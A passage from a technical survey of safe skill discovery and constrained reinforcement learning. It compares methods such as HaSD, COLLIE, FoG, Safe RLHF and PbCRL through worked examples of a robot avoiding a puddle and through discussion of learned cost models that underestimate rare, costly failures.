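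This treats $\beta$ as a setting that trades off variety against reward. An owner setting a safety limit needs to know which states are acceptable, and cannot tell that from a value of 0.5 on a rescaled score. Neither environment contained a hazard, so the experiments did not measure how often the robot went somewhere it shouldn't.

### What the cut-off restricts

The threshold decides which states reach the discriminator. It blocks no action, and the robot can drive anywhere that its motors will take it.

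The rarity term can push the robot into the puddle. Suppose a dry tile scores 0.9 and the current skill spends 5% of its time there. The preference and rarity terms add up to $0.9+3.0=3.9$. A wet tile scores only 0.1, but the skill has spent just 0.1% of its time on it, so the total is $0.1+6.9=7.0$. The distinctness term counteracts this, since a wet tile is untypical of every code. The outcome depends on the relative sizes of the rarity and distinctness terms, and the robot may get wet many times before the rarity term shrinks enough to stop pushing it there.

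Training the final skills removes both the rarity term and the preference term. A skill then earns reward for being in states typical of its patch, and the agent isn't specifically penalized for driving through the puddle to get there. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) later tested CDP in a round room with four hazards and found that it chose varied, safe goals but reached some of them by bad routes. It also performed worse overall than LSD, a skill-discovery method that uses no preferences.

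CDP also has to collect bad examples before it can learn to avoid them. Until the robot has been in the puddle, CDP has no segment from there to show the owner, and the puddle's score is a guess based on other parts of the floor. A real robot may break if it has to fall down the stairs to provide a bad example. Once the model has improved, CDP samples more trajectories from regions that already score highly. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this makes better use of each question. It also makes bad examples scarce again.

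An advantage of not blocking any region is that if the model wrongly scores a clean corner below $\beta$, the rarity term still takes the robot there, and new comparisons can correct the mistake.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) takes the stricter approach for skill discovery on real robots, where a fall can break the machine. Its method, URSA, requires every skill $z$ to satisfy

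$$C(s,z)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i c_{t+i}\Big]\le 0,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. In CDP, enough novelty can outweigh a low preference score. URSA's formulation does not let a varied set of skills make up for an unsafe one. However, URSA also has to estimate $C$ from experience, so its formula does not guarantee that the robot never falls while learning.

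### Turning the reward down in bad places

A less abrupt alternative to a cut-off is to reward exploration less where people dislike the robot's behaviour, as Luan and colleagues do in COLLIE. They also avoid training a separate reward network, because they think such networks are unreliable when labels are scarce. A labeller marks single segments as good, neutral or bad, and all the states in a segment share its label.

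To extend these labels to other states, COLLIE learns a map $\phi$ from unlabelled experience that keeps states close together if the robot can get from one to the other in few steps. This helps because a robot that is standing and one that has fallen over can have almost the same coordinates. Let $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances on this map from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. The state's weight is

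$$w(s)=\frac{e^{-d_1}+2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}},$$

and the robot's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$w(s)\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z.$$

The second factor rewards movement across the map in the direction given by the code $z$. A state at distance 0.5 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a good one has a weight of 0.30. Swapping the distances to the bad and good examples raises the weight to 1.70, so the reward for the same movement is almost six times as large.

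With 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each, COLLIE scored 1,333 on the northward task, compared with −1,426 for METRA and 1,381 for a version with a hand-designed weight. With ten labels, COLLIE averaged 801, and its scores varied widely between runs. On a task that required the robot to stay within a range, COLLIE scored 362. Another method, which trained a classifier on labels collected in the same way, scored −428 on that task, although it had nearly matched COLLIE on the northward one. A program gave the labels. Luan and colleagues did not run CDP for comparison.

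But the weight never reaches zero, so moving through a hazard can still earn reward. In the Safety Gym task, even the hand-designed weight gave a score of −20.8, meaning the robot visited more unsafe squares than safe ones. Good labels and a good model cannot fix this if the reward is too weak to keep the robot out.

When the owner wants several kinds of skill, a region defined by a single score has another limitation, because comparing a clip of sweeping with a clip of fetching doesn't tell the robot that both are welcome. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask the labeller to name the kind of behaviour in each segment or mark it irrelevant. They prove that, under their model of how a program would ask for preferences, the chance that a comparison is informative about a wanted kind is inversely proportional to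 the number of kinds, while the chance for a named label does not shrink. In a room with 2 to 16 wanted sectors, the coverage of their earlier preference-based method worsened markedly from four sectors onwards.

The same study includes a rare check on simulated labels. The researchers labelled 400 segments themselves in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, even though the two sets of labels differed 30% of the time. Even people who know a task as well as its designers may label it quite differently from the program that simulates their labels.

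### Choosing from behaviour already recorded

The owner can avoid some of the danger by having the robot learn skills from old recordings. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called SkiP, which starts with a mixed collection of trajectories and uses human judgments to decide how much to learn from each. SkiP represents each skill as a code that stands for a sequence of ten actions.

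A labeller marks some of the recorded trajectories as preferred or not, one at a time, and a classifier learns to give any trajectory $\tau$ a probability $P(\tau)$ of being preferred. The program then fits the skills by maximising

$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[P(\tau)\,\ell(\tau)\big],$$

where $\ell(\tau)$ measures how well the skills reproduce the recorded actions, with a penalty that keeps the codes well organised. CDP's threshold keeps a state or drops it, whereas SkiP gives every recording some influence. One with a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.1.

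The tests used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The collection contained 601 expert trajectories and 601 from a policy that acted at random, and a program labelled 120 of them. SkiP then trained on each of six tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, with 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks. On five of the six, it eventually matched a method that had only expert trajectories and the true reward, but it solved none without the 120 labels.

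Fitting the skills requires no new exploration, so the robot can learn from a recorded accident without repeating it. But half of the recordings came from experts, and distinguishing expert movement from random movement is much easier than distinguishing a sensible crossing from a slightly careless one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which learns skills from preference data itself, notes that SkiP still depends on demonstrations. SkiP's robot also explores again when it practises a task, and the preferred skills make bad behaviour less likely but still possible.

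### Using preferences to explore further

Preferences can also lead an agent to explore further. In *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use them for tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it has done many things right. In one task, an agent on a 26-by-36 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Only the treasure gives a reward, and an agent moving at random almost never reaches it.

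Their method, LOPE, does not fit a reward model. It keeps the eight best trajectories found so far, and a labeller compares every new trajectory with all eight, so 20 new trajectories require 160 comparisons. Each round of training has two steps. The program adjusts the policy to earn more of the task's own reward, and then adjusts it again to bring its trajectories closer to the eight. It measures the distance between trajectories $\tau$ and $\upsilon$ by

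$$d(\tau,\upsilon)=\mathbb E[k(s_\tau,s'_\tau)]-2\,\mathbb E[k(s_\tau,s_\upsilon)]+\mathbb E[k(s_\upsilon,s'_\upsilon)],$$

where $s_\tau$ and $s'_\tau$ are states drawn at random from $\tau$, $s_\upsilon$ and $s'_\upsilon$ are drawn from $\upsilon$, and $k$ measures how similar two states are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for identical states and 0 for distant ones. Two trajectories that stay on the same spot are then 0 apart, and two that stay on distant spots are 2 apart. This gives the policy a direction to move in even when no trajectory has earned any reward.

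LOPE learned the grid task faster than the other methods. Without the preference step, it never found the treasure, and without the reward step, it found the treasure but learned slowly. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, LOPE learned to reach the goal, while PEBBLE never earned any reward. The preferences came from rules that favoured trajectories passing the key, the door and the treasure room in the grid task, or the corners in the maze, so much of LOPE's success came from a labeller that already knew the route. In a test that mislabelled up to 30% of preferences, LOPE did best when none were mislabelled.

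LOPE keeps only the best eight trajectories, so it discards the bad examples needed to set a limit. Early in training, all eight might cut through the puddle, and the robot would learn to follow them until it found a better crossing.

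## Weighing preference against diversity over the whole path

The preferred-region method can't stop a skill from crossing the puddle to reach clean floor. Hussonnois and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, which few people would want.

Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD) gives every step the sum of two rewards, one for variety and one for being the sort of step people like, instead of using a preferred region. A bad route therefore lowers a skill's total reward even if the skill ends well.

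### Adding the two rewards

While acting on code $z$, the robot earns

$$r=\alpha\,\hat r(s,a)+\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. The program fits the learned reward $\hat r$ to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, and $\alpha$ sets how much preference counts against variety. Hussonnois and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$ throughout their tests of the basic method.

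The diversity term comes from LSD. A network $\phi$ places every state on a map, and the term rewards movement across the map in the direction of $z$. The network could inflate this reward by stretching the map, so training requires

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le d(x,y)$$

for any two states $x$ and $y$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance between them. The robot can then travel far on the map only by changing its actual state a lot. Unlike in DIAYN, a skill that stands still gets no diversity reward.

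Over a whole run, leaving out the discount on later steps, the intermediate positions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z=\big(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\big)^{\top}z.$$

The diversity reward therefore depends only on where the run starts and ends, so only the learned reward can distinguish a good route from a bad one.

Suppose the map matches the floor in metres, $z$ points east with length 1, and the robot moves 0.1 metres per step for 75 steps. Driving straight through the puddle takes it 7.5 metres east, with ten wet steps. Going round takes it 6 metres east, with none. If the learned reward is −1 for a wet step and 0 for a dry one, then with $\alpha=0.2$ the straight route scores 5.5 and the detour scores 6, so the robot goes round. With $\alpha=0.1$ the straight route scores 6.5, so the robot drives through the puddle. If the puddle were half as wide and the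 detour just as long, the robot would drive through it even with $\alpha=0.2$, so a fixed weight does not guarantee a limit on the number of wet steps.

The learned reward has no fixed zero, which does no harm here because all the runs are equally long. It also has no fixed unit, so doubling all the learned scores has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 could therefore make one robot cautious and another careless.

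### Choosing the balance after training

Training starts without labels. The program first sets $\alpha$ to zero and the robot just spreads out, which gives people varied behaviour to compare, as in PEBBLE. HaSD then keeps the diversity reward for the rest of training. In the navigation task, this first phase lasted 30,000 of a million steps, or 400 runs, and nothing steered the robot away from hazards during it. Under the listed settings, people then label 128 comparisons in each of ten sessions, spaced 12,000 steps apart. Labelling would therefore end before a sixth of the training is over, so people would never judge what the robot learns later.

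The owner can't know in advance which $\alpha$ will give a sensible balance, and retraining for each value would require more labels. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore developed a second version, α-HaSD, which makes $\alpha$ an input to the policy alongside the code. At the start of each run, the program draws $\alpha$ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and uses it to calculate the reward. All five values share one set of labels and one learned reward. After training, the owner can try different values and keep the one whose skills look best.

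In the navigation task, the skills at $\alpha=0$ resembled LSD's and covered the hazards too. Higher values of $\alpha$ reduced coverage but matched the preferences more closely. The policy behaved well at values between those it had trained on, but not outside that range. An owner who wants more caution than $\alpha=1$ provides therefore can't get it by raising $\alpha$ further.

Being able to choose later has a safety drawback, because the finished policy still contains the skills that ignore people's preferences, and a wrong setting is enough to bring them back. Hussonnois and colleagues also warn that a negative $\alpha$ can produce skills that go against those preferences.

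### Reaching goals in a room with hazards

In the navigation task, a robot starts in the middle of a round room with four fixed hazards and moves for 75 steps. A program gave the labels, using a reward that at each step equalled the robot's distance from the start, plus the distance it moved in that step, minus 1 if it was in a hazard. The labels therefore favoured travelling far as well as staying safe. If the robot moved the same distance in two steps, being in a hazard scored the same as being on safe floor one unit closer to the start.

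To test whether the skills were useful, the researchers trained a controller to reach random goals by picking a skill at every step. It earned a reward only when it reached a goal and received no information about the hazards. The comparison included two versions of SMERL, a method that first looks for behaviour with a high reward and then varies it. The figures below are averages over nine training runs, with 1,000 goals in the evaluation.

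| Method | What the skills optimise | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD | Variety plus learned reward | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | Variety, measured by distance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with preferences | Learned reward first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL | True reward first, then variety | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | Variety, measured by recognisability | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Adding preferences to LSD cut the cost by 44% and lost only one goal in a hundred. Putting preference first cut the cost further but left nearly a third of the goals unreached, probably because those skills covered less of the room. SMERL had a higher cost with the true reward than with a learned one, so the order of preference and diversity can't be the whole explanation.

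The remaining cost of 6.7 is unsurprising because HaSD evaluates each skill along its own path, whereas the controller can switch skills at every step and produce a path that no single skill would follow. This test did not include the preferred-region method, but in a separate comparison that method's skills did worse overall than HaSD's.

Scoring every step can't capture every preference about a path. In another test, the simulated labeller preferred L-shaped routes. A single position doesn't show whether the robot has just turned a corner, so the researchers had to include the last three positions in the state before the robot could learn these routes. An owner who dislikes jerky driving would face the same problem if the state contained only the robot's position.

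### Robots that the diversity reward failed to move

Hussonnois and colleagues then ran experiments in Safety-Gymnasium with five robots: Point, Car, Racecar, the four-legged Doggo and Ant. The robots crossed a square room with four hazards in runs of 200 steps. A program again gave the labels, this time subtracting 100 for a step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall. The robots' sensor readings of nearby hazards disrupted the diversity objective, so the researchers excluded them from the input to $\phi$.

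With Point and Racecar, the results resembled those in the round room. LSD covered a lot of floor but often entered hazards, while HaSD balanced coverage and safety better. With Car, Doggo and Ant, LSD failed to learn useful skills. Its cost was low because its robots covered little ground, so the low cost is not evidence of safety.

The failure also affected HaSD, whose diversity term no longer drove exploration for those three robots. HaSD had to rely mainly on the learned reward, which could still encourage movement because the labels favoured distance. If the owner had labelled for safety alone, standing still would have scored well. Results for these robots therefore provide little evidence of how well the method balances two working objectives.

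In a further test, the same five robots pushed a box, and the labeller preferred runs that moved it far from where it started. With every robot, HaSD's skills pushed the box to more of the room than LSD's did. These preferences described a goal, so the result is stronger evidence that HaSD makes skills useful than that it keeps them safe.

### Fewer labels, and labels from people

The main experiments placed no deliberate limit on labels. When Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of labels in the round room, the skills matched the preferences less and less. With 40 labels, HaSD did about as well as LSD, which uses none. SMERL with preferences suffered more from the reductions because it starts by maximising the learned reward, so errors in that reward affect everything it learns afterwards. HaSD still learns varied skills when the preference model is poor. That helps an owner who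 wants a broad set of skills, but a robot that goes back to exploring everywhere will also enter the puddle.

The researchers also gave 1,400 labels themselves in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. They could work this quickly because each segment appeared as a still image of the path rather than a video. The segments came from earlier training runs. A reward model fitted to these labels then supplied the comparison labels in place of a person while α-HaSD trained.

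They measured the result by *hypervolume*, which is higher when a collection of skill sets scores well at several balances of coverage and preference. For example, a skill set scoring 0.8 for coverage and 0.6 for preference covers a rectangle of area 0.48. A second set scoring 0.5 and 0.9 adds 0.15, the area of its rectangle that lies outside the first. The hypervolume was similar to that obtained with the true reward, though noisier.

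This shows that the method can work despite the errors in a reward learned from human labels. However, the people who gave those labels had designed the task, and they never saw the skills that their labels helped to produce. If the fitted reward scored a new kind of path wrongly, the stand-in labeller would repeat the mistake in every later comparison.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Three later methods also steer skills as they develop, but without comparisons. FoG, by Yang, gets its judgments from *foundation models*, large models trained on broad collections of text or images. In semantically relevant skill discovery (SRSD), by Hussonnois and colleagues, people name the kind of behaviour in a segment, and in COLLIE they rate a segment as good, neutral or bad.

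FoG and COLLIE also multiply the diversity reward by a score where HaSD adds one. FoG's reward is

$$r=f(s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z,$$

where $f(s')$ is 1 for a desirable state and a smaller number $\kappa$ for any other. Most of the experiments set $\kappa$ to zero. The diversity term comes from METRA, which measures distance on the map by the number of steps between states.

When the program can read the robot's exact state, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring rule. For example, when asked whether a simulated cheetah had flipped over, the chatbot wrote code that checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the program has only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare each image with two descriptions, such as "flips over" and "stands normally". The state counts as desirable if the image is closer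 to the second description.

In the cheetah task with camera images, the cheetah flipped in more than 70% of episodes with METRA and more than 35% with DoDont, which learns from example videos of good and bad behaviour. FoG had the lowest rate of all the methods and explored about as widely as METRA and DoDont. Agents trained on CLIP's scores alone hardly moved. The scores were noisy from one step to the next, so they worked better as a filter on another reward than as the goal.

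Multiplication can remove the reward for crossing a hazard, but it can't penalize the crossing. In the puddle example, setting $\kappa$ to zero removes the reward for ten steps of 0.1 metres. The straight route still earns 6.5, compared with 6 for the detour, so the robot drives through the puddle. With HaSD's sum, it takes the detour at $\alpha=0.2$.

The strictest setting can also limit exploration. When Yang trained a four-legged robot not to flip, $\kappa=0$ kept flips below 20%, but the robot almost always stayed near its starting point. With $\kappa=0.1$, it stopped flipping and explored much further. Training for two preferences at once also worked badly. A cheetah trained to avoid both flipping and the right side of the track learned only not to flip.

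Luan and colleagues compared the two forms of reward in COLLIE. Adding their score to the diversity reward, instead of multiplying, lowered the result from 1,333 to 1,161 on the northward task and from 1,149 to 354 on a task with four holes to avoid. But they tested only one weighting. Their score runs from 0 to 2, while a step can move the robot at most 1 unit on the map, so the added score could easily outweigh the diversity reward. A smaller weight, like HaSD's, might have done better.

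### Naming and rating behaviour

In SRSD, a network learns to predict the name that a person would give a segment, or the answer "irrelevant". Part of each skill's code specifies one of the wanted kinds, and the skill earns

$$r^{\text{rel}}=\log p(\text{its assigned kind}\mid s,a)$$

on top of rewards for variety and exploration. A step that the network gives a 0.8 probability of being sweeping earns a sweeping skill −0.22, and a step with a probability of 0.05 earns it −3.0. Assigning kinds in advance stops all the skills from settling on the easiest one. As in HaSD, training opens without labels, and the weight on $r^{\text{rel}}$ then rises from 0 to 1 as the labels come in.

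Comparisons can waste many questions when there are several wanted kinds of segment. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among the wanted kinds. A comparison teaches the program about one wanted kind, such as sweeping, only if one segment shows it and the other doesn't. In the researchers' model, a random pair does this 11% of the time with four wanted kinds and 3% of the time with 16. A request for a name produces a wanted kind 50% of the time in both cases.

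The researchers tested SRSD on four simulated walking and running robots against HaSD, which they had extended to handle several kinds of preference. Each method received 1,400 simulated labels. SRSD had a better than even chance of beating HaSD on a randomly chosen task, but this advantage was statistically significant only after further training on specific tasks. With only 40 labels, SRSD's skills still did better before further training than those of ComSD, a method that uses no human judgments. HaSD had gained almost nothing from 40 labels, but that was in a different environment, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

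SRSD's way of choosing questions would be risky for learning a safety limit. It sorts candidate segments by predicted kind, discards those predicted to be irrelevant and asks about equal numbers of each remaining kind. With this rule, more than half of the labels for every robot named a wanted kind, compared with as few as 2% for one robot when segments were chosen at random. But a robot lying still and a robot sitting in the puddle both count as irrelevant, so the labels never distinguish useless behavior from dangerous behavior, and the rule is meant to avoid questions about either.

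The ratings in COLLIE do separate them. Luan and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons because people often can't tell which of two segments is better, especially before anyone has decided what the robot is for. With only 40 ratings available, COLLIE asks people to rate the segments least like those already rated. On the task with holes, it scored 1,149 this way, compared with 634 when it chose segments at random and 1,034 when it chose those with the most uncertain ratings. COLLIE also phases in the ratings over the first fifth of training, because sudden changes in the score disrupted the early skills.

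The researchers also used human raters in five training runs, on a task where the robot had to stay within a circle. The raters read a description of the task and saw drawings of the robot's path, and each run used 40 of their ratings. COLLIE scored 361 on average with human ratings and 362 with simulated ones. Unlike in the HaSD test, people's answers were used directly in training. But it is easy to see whether a drawn path leaves a circle, and most people would give the same answers as the program that simulated the ratings.

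For SRSD, the simulated labels were a less accurate substitute for human ones. Many of the disagreements probably involved paths that people accepted and the program rejected because they ended just outside a target area. People may be similarly lenient about the edge of a hazard, where an owner would want them to be strict.

### Routes that remain unsafe or unexplored

None of these methods kept every path safe. On the task with holes, 91% of the squares that COLLIE's skills visited were safe, compared with 75% for METRA. Luan and colleagues also tested randomly chosen skills, without further training, on a task reward that subtracted 20 for every step in an unsafe area. When the safe area was the circle, COLLIE averaged −913, slightly worse than LSD's −894. COLLIE's best skill scored 674, so a controller that chose skills carefully could do well, but a skill picked at random was likely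 to leave the circle.

FoG has a more basic difficulty with routes because it scores one state at a time. Each moment of the walk with the glass of water might look harmless in a still image. Yang acknowledges that FoG may miss what is wrong with a whole process and suggests scoring sequences of states instead.

Avoiding a hazard can also leave the floor behind it unexplored. In the task with holes, neither COLLIE nor a version with a hand-designed score learned skills that went behind them, because a skill whose code points north gets the most diversity reward by going round the hole and continuing north. Turning back in behind the hole would use up steps without taking it any further. Luan and colleagues tried codes with four dimensions instead of two, and the gaps remained. HaSD's diversity term has the same form, so it probably leaves similar gaps when every run starts in the same place.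 If the door were directly behind the puddle, the robot might need a controller to switch between skills on the way.

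## Training a policy under a learned cost limit

In HaSD, the owner chooses the weight that balances variety against preference, and at some weights the robot still drives through the puddle. When training under a cost limit, the owner instead chooses how much cost is acceptable, and the training program looks for the weight that keeps the robot within that limit.

### Adjusting the penalty as training goes on

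The training program has to solve a constrained Markov decision process, keeping the average total cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below the limit $d$ while raising the average total reward $J_r(\pi)$ as far as it can. Researchers usually give later steps less weight through a discount $\gamma$ just below 1, so the cost becomes

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the reward has the same form.

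With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a wet step 100 steps into a run counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start. An owner who thinks in wet steps per run should therefore also check the undiscounted count.

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine both quantities in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The number $\lambda\ge 0$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and it works as a price on cost. Training repeats three steps:

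1. run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost;
2. adjust the policy to raise its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost;
3. update the price, using a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\}.$$

Suppose the average cost is 27, the limit is 20, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.5. The cost is 7 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.35 to 0.85. If the next policy has a cost of 16, the multiplier falls by 0.2 to 0.65. If the policy stays under the limit long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and the robot pursues reward alone.

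Raising the multiplier changes which actions training makes more likely. For example, an action might bring 2 more reward and 3 more cost than the policy's average. At a multiplier of 0.5, its net advantage is $2 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, so training makes it more likely. At 0.85, its net advantage is $2 - 0.85 \times 3 = -0.55$, so training makes it less likely.

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used in their benchmark, applies this scheme to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. RLSF and most of the methods below train their policies with PPO-Lagrangian. When the cost is learned, $\hat c$ replaces $c$. If safety labels have fixed the zero point of the score, the limit also becomes zero.

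Li and colleagues prove that training with a learned cost converges to a policy that is at least locally optimal within the limit. Their proof assumes that the cost model updates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The proof covers only the limit on the learned cost, so the policy may still exceed the limit on the true cost.

### How a fixed penalty lets reward buy violations

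Suppose each short cut through the puddle earns the robot one extra point and adds 2 units of cost, and a run has time for 40 of them. With a fixed penalty of 0.4 per unit of cost, every short cut is worth $1-0.8=0.2$ points. The penalty is the same for each one, so the robot takes all 40, for a total cost of 80. A penalty of 0.6 would stop it from taking any, but doubling the reward for reaching the door would make the short cuts worthwhile again.

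With a limit of 20, the multiplier rises until the penalty for a short cut cancels its benefit, whatever the reward. But in this example, the robot's best policy is to take all 40 short cuts when the multiplier is below 0.5 and none when it is above. The multiplier may therefore swing back and forth around 0.5, producing policies that break the limit in some rounds and leave the allowance unused in others. The policies can average the right number of short cuts over many rounds even though the last one takes too many or too few.

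Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to multipliers for this reason. They go back to a fixed weight $w$ but charge it only on cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-w\max\{J_c(\pi)-d,\ 0\}.$$

In the example, the first ten short cuts now carry no penalty. With a weight of 0.6, the eleventh would earn one point but incur a penalty of 1.2, so the robot stops at ten, exactly on the limit. Any weight above 0.5 has this effect, so the owner doesn't need to find an exact value. With an ordinary penalty, a weight above 0.5 would rule out all short cuts.

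Pandit and colleagues prove that the cost exceeds the limit by no more than $\varepsilon$ if the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Breaking the limit can gain the policy at most $R_{\max}$, so a larger penalty would outweigh the gain. With rewards between 0 and 10, keeping the excess to at most 0.1 takes a weight of 100. Their theorem also allows negative rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, but a policy could then gain $2R_{\max}$, and the weight would have to be twice as large. In practice, they use a moderate weight that isn't based on $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained. Like the multiplier, their penalty limits the average cost rather than the cost of each response.

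### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) brought training under a learned cost limit to language models. If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but far more harmful. A labeller who has to pick the better answer overall must weigh helpfulness against harm, and different labellers will weigh them differently.

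Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model. A cost of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, as an imagined trajectory at the limit does for trajectories.

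Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead and added a margin $d$:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The average has a weakness here, because a very harmless answer has a negative cost and so makes up for a harmful one. If 95% of answers cost −5 and 5% cost 20, the average is −3.75. This meets the limit even with a margin of 3, although one answer in twenty is badly unsafe.

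Human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, became both more helpful and less harmful over three rounds of training. Adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training worked better than a fixed weighting. Both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs in the first round's data, and in 1,973 of about 33,300 pairs in the third round's. The prompts also changed between rounds, partly because people began writing new ones to provoke harmful answers, so the fall is only a rough measure of the improvement. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related set of human safety labels, also reports a shift towards lower costs after this training, but it measured the shift with a cost model rather than human evaluators.

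Li and colleagues later compared Safe RLHF with plain PPO, training the small model Llama-3.2-1B on the same human data and using another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. Safe RLHF had a win rate of 79.4% for helpfulness and 76.5% for harmlessness, compared with 72.5% and 60.7% for plain PPO. Its score under the helpfulness model was also higher, at 4.05 against 2.78. A constraint shouldn't raise that score by itself, so part of the gap probably reflects how well each run happened to train.

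Pandit and colleagues criticise the cost model because comparisons force it to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. They argue that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero, since five answers make ten comparisons but have only five safety labels. This objection seems overstated. A model can rank five safe answers and keep all their costs below zero, for example by giving them costs from −5 to −1. Also, in the loss that Dai and colleagues print, an answer's safety label enters once for every pair that contains the answer, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

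Pandit and colleagues give examples of errors by the Safe RLHF cost model. In one, the prompt asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this answer unsafe, apparently because of the words in it. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safety labels alone, and it agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. People preferred the resulting chatbot to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons.

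Researchers have since extended Safe RLHF in several directions:

- Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, apply it to models that take images as well as text. The training procedure in *Safe RLHF-V* updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it above zero. It also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier doesn't produce huge changes to the policy.
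- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the lack of any formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. An average cost just below zero in a sample of answers may be luck, so the method requires enough evidence that the true average is below zero too.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

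All these methods still limit a learned cost.

### A correct ranking with the wrong average

A cost model can rank every run correctly and still report the wrong average. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs. In 90 of them the cost is 5, and in the other ten it is 200, because the robot got tangled in the cables. The average is

$$0.9\times5+0.1\times200=24.5,$$

which breaks a limit of 20. Now suppose a cost model scores the good runs correctly at 5 but gives the bad ones 60. Every comparison between a good run and a bad one comes out right. So does every safety label, because 60 is over the limit as well. But the average is now 10.5, and the multiplier falls when it should rise.

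More labels of the same kind would do little to move the bad runs from 60 to 200, because the model already predicts those labels with near certainty.

Li and colleagues argue that this is common because the true costs of robot runs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most runs have a low cost and a few have a very high one. One accident tends to lead to others, as when a robot hits one obstacle and is still surrounded by more. They found that the costs learned by a plain Bradley–Terry model were spread more symmetrically. On Goal, this model predicted 85% of labels correctly, and the policy trained on it had an average learned cost of 0.12, just above the limit of zero, but its true cost was 27.0, well over the true limit of 20.

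Ranking accuracy also did not predict which cost model would give the safer policy. On Button, where a robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles, the plain model ranked 82% of pairs correctly and the one Li and colleagues propose ranked 80%. But the policy trained with the plain model had a true cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, while the policy trained with theirs had a true cost of 37.5.

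### The dead zone, the variance term and two stages of training

Their method is preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). It keeps the comparisons and the safety labels but asks more of the unsafe runs. For an unsafe run $\tau$, it replaces the usual loss of $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$ with

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big),$$

where $\delta>0$ is the width of a *dead zone* above the limit. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes the cost up with a force of 0.27. A dead zone of 1 raises this to 0.5. The loss for safe runs doesn't change, so the bad runs move further from the limit and the average rises.

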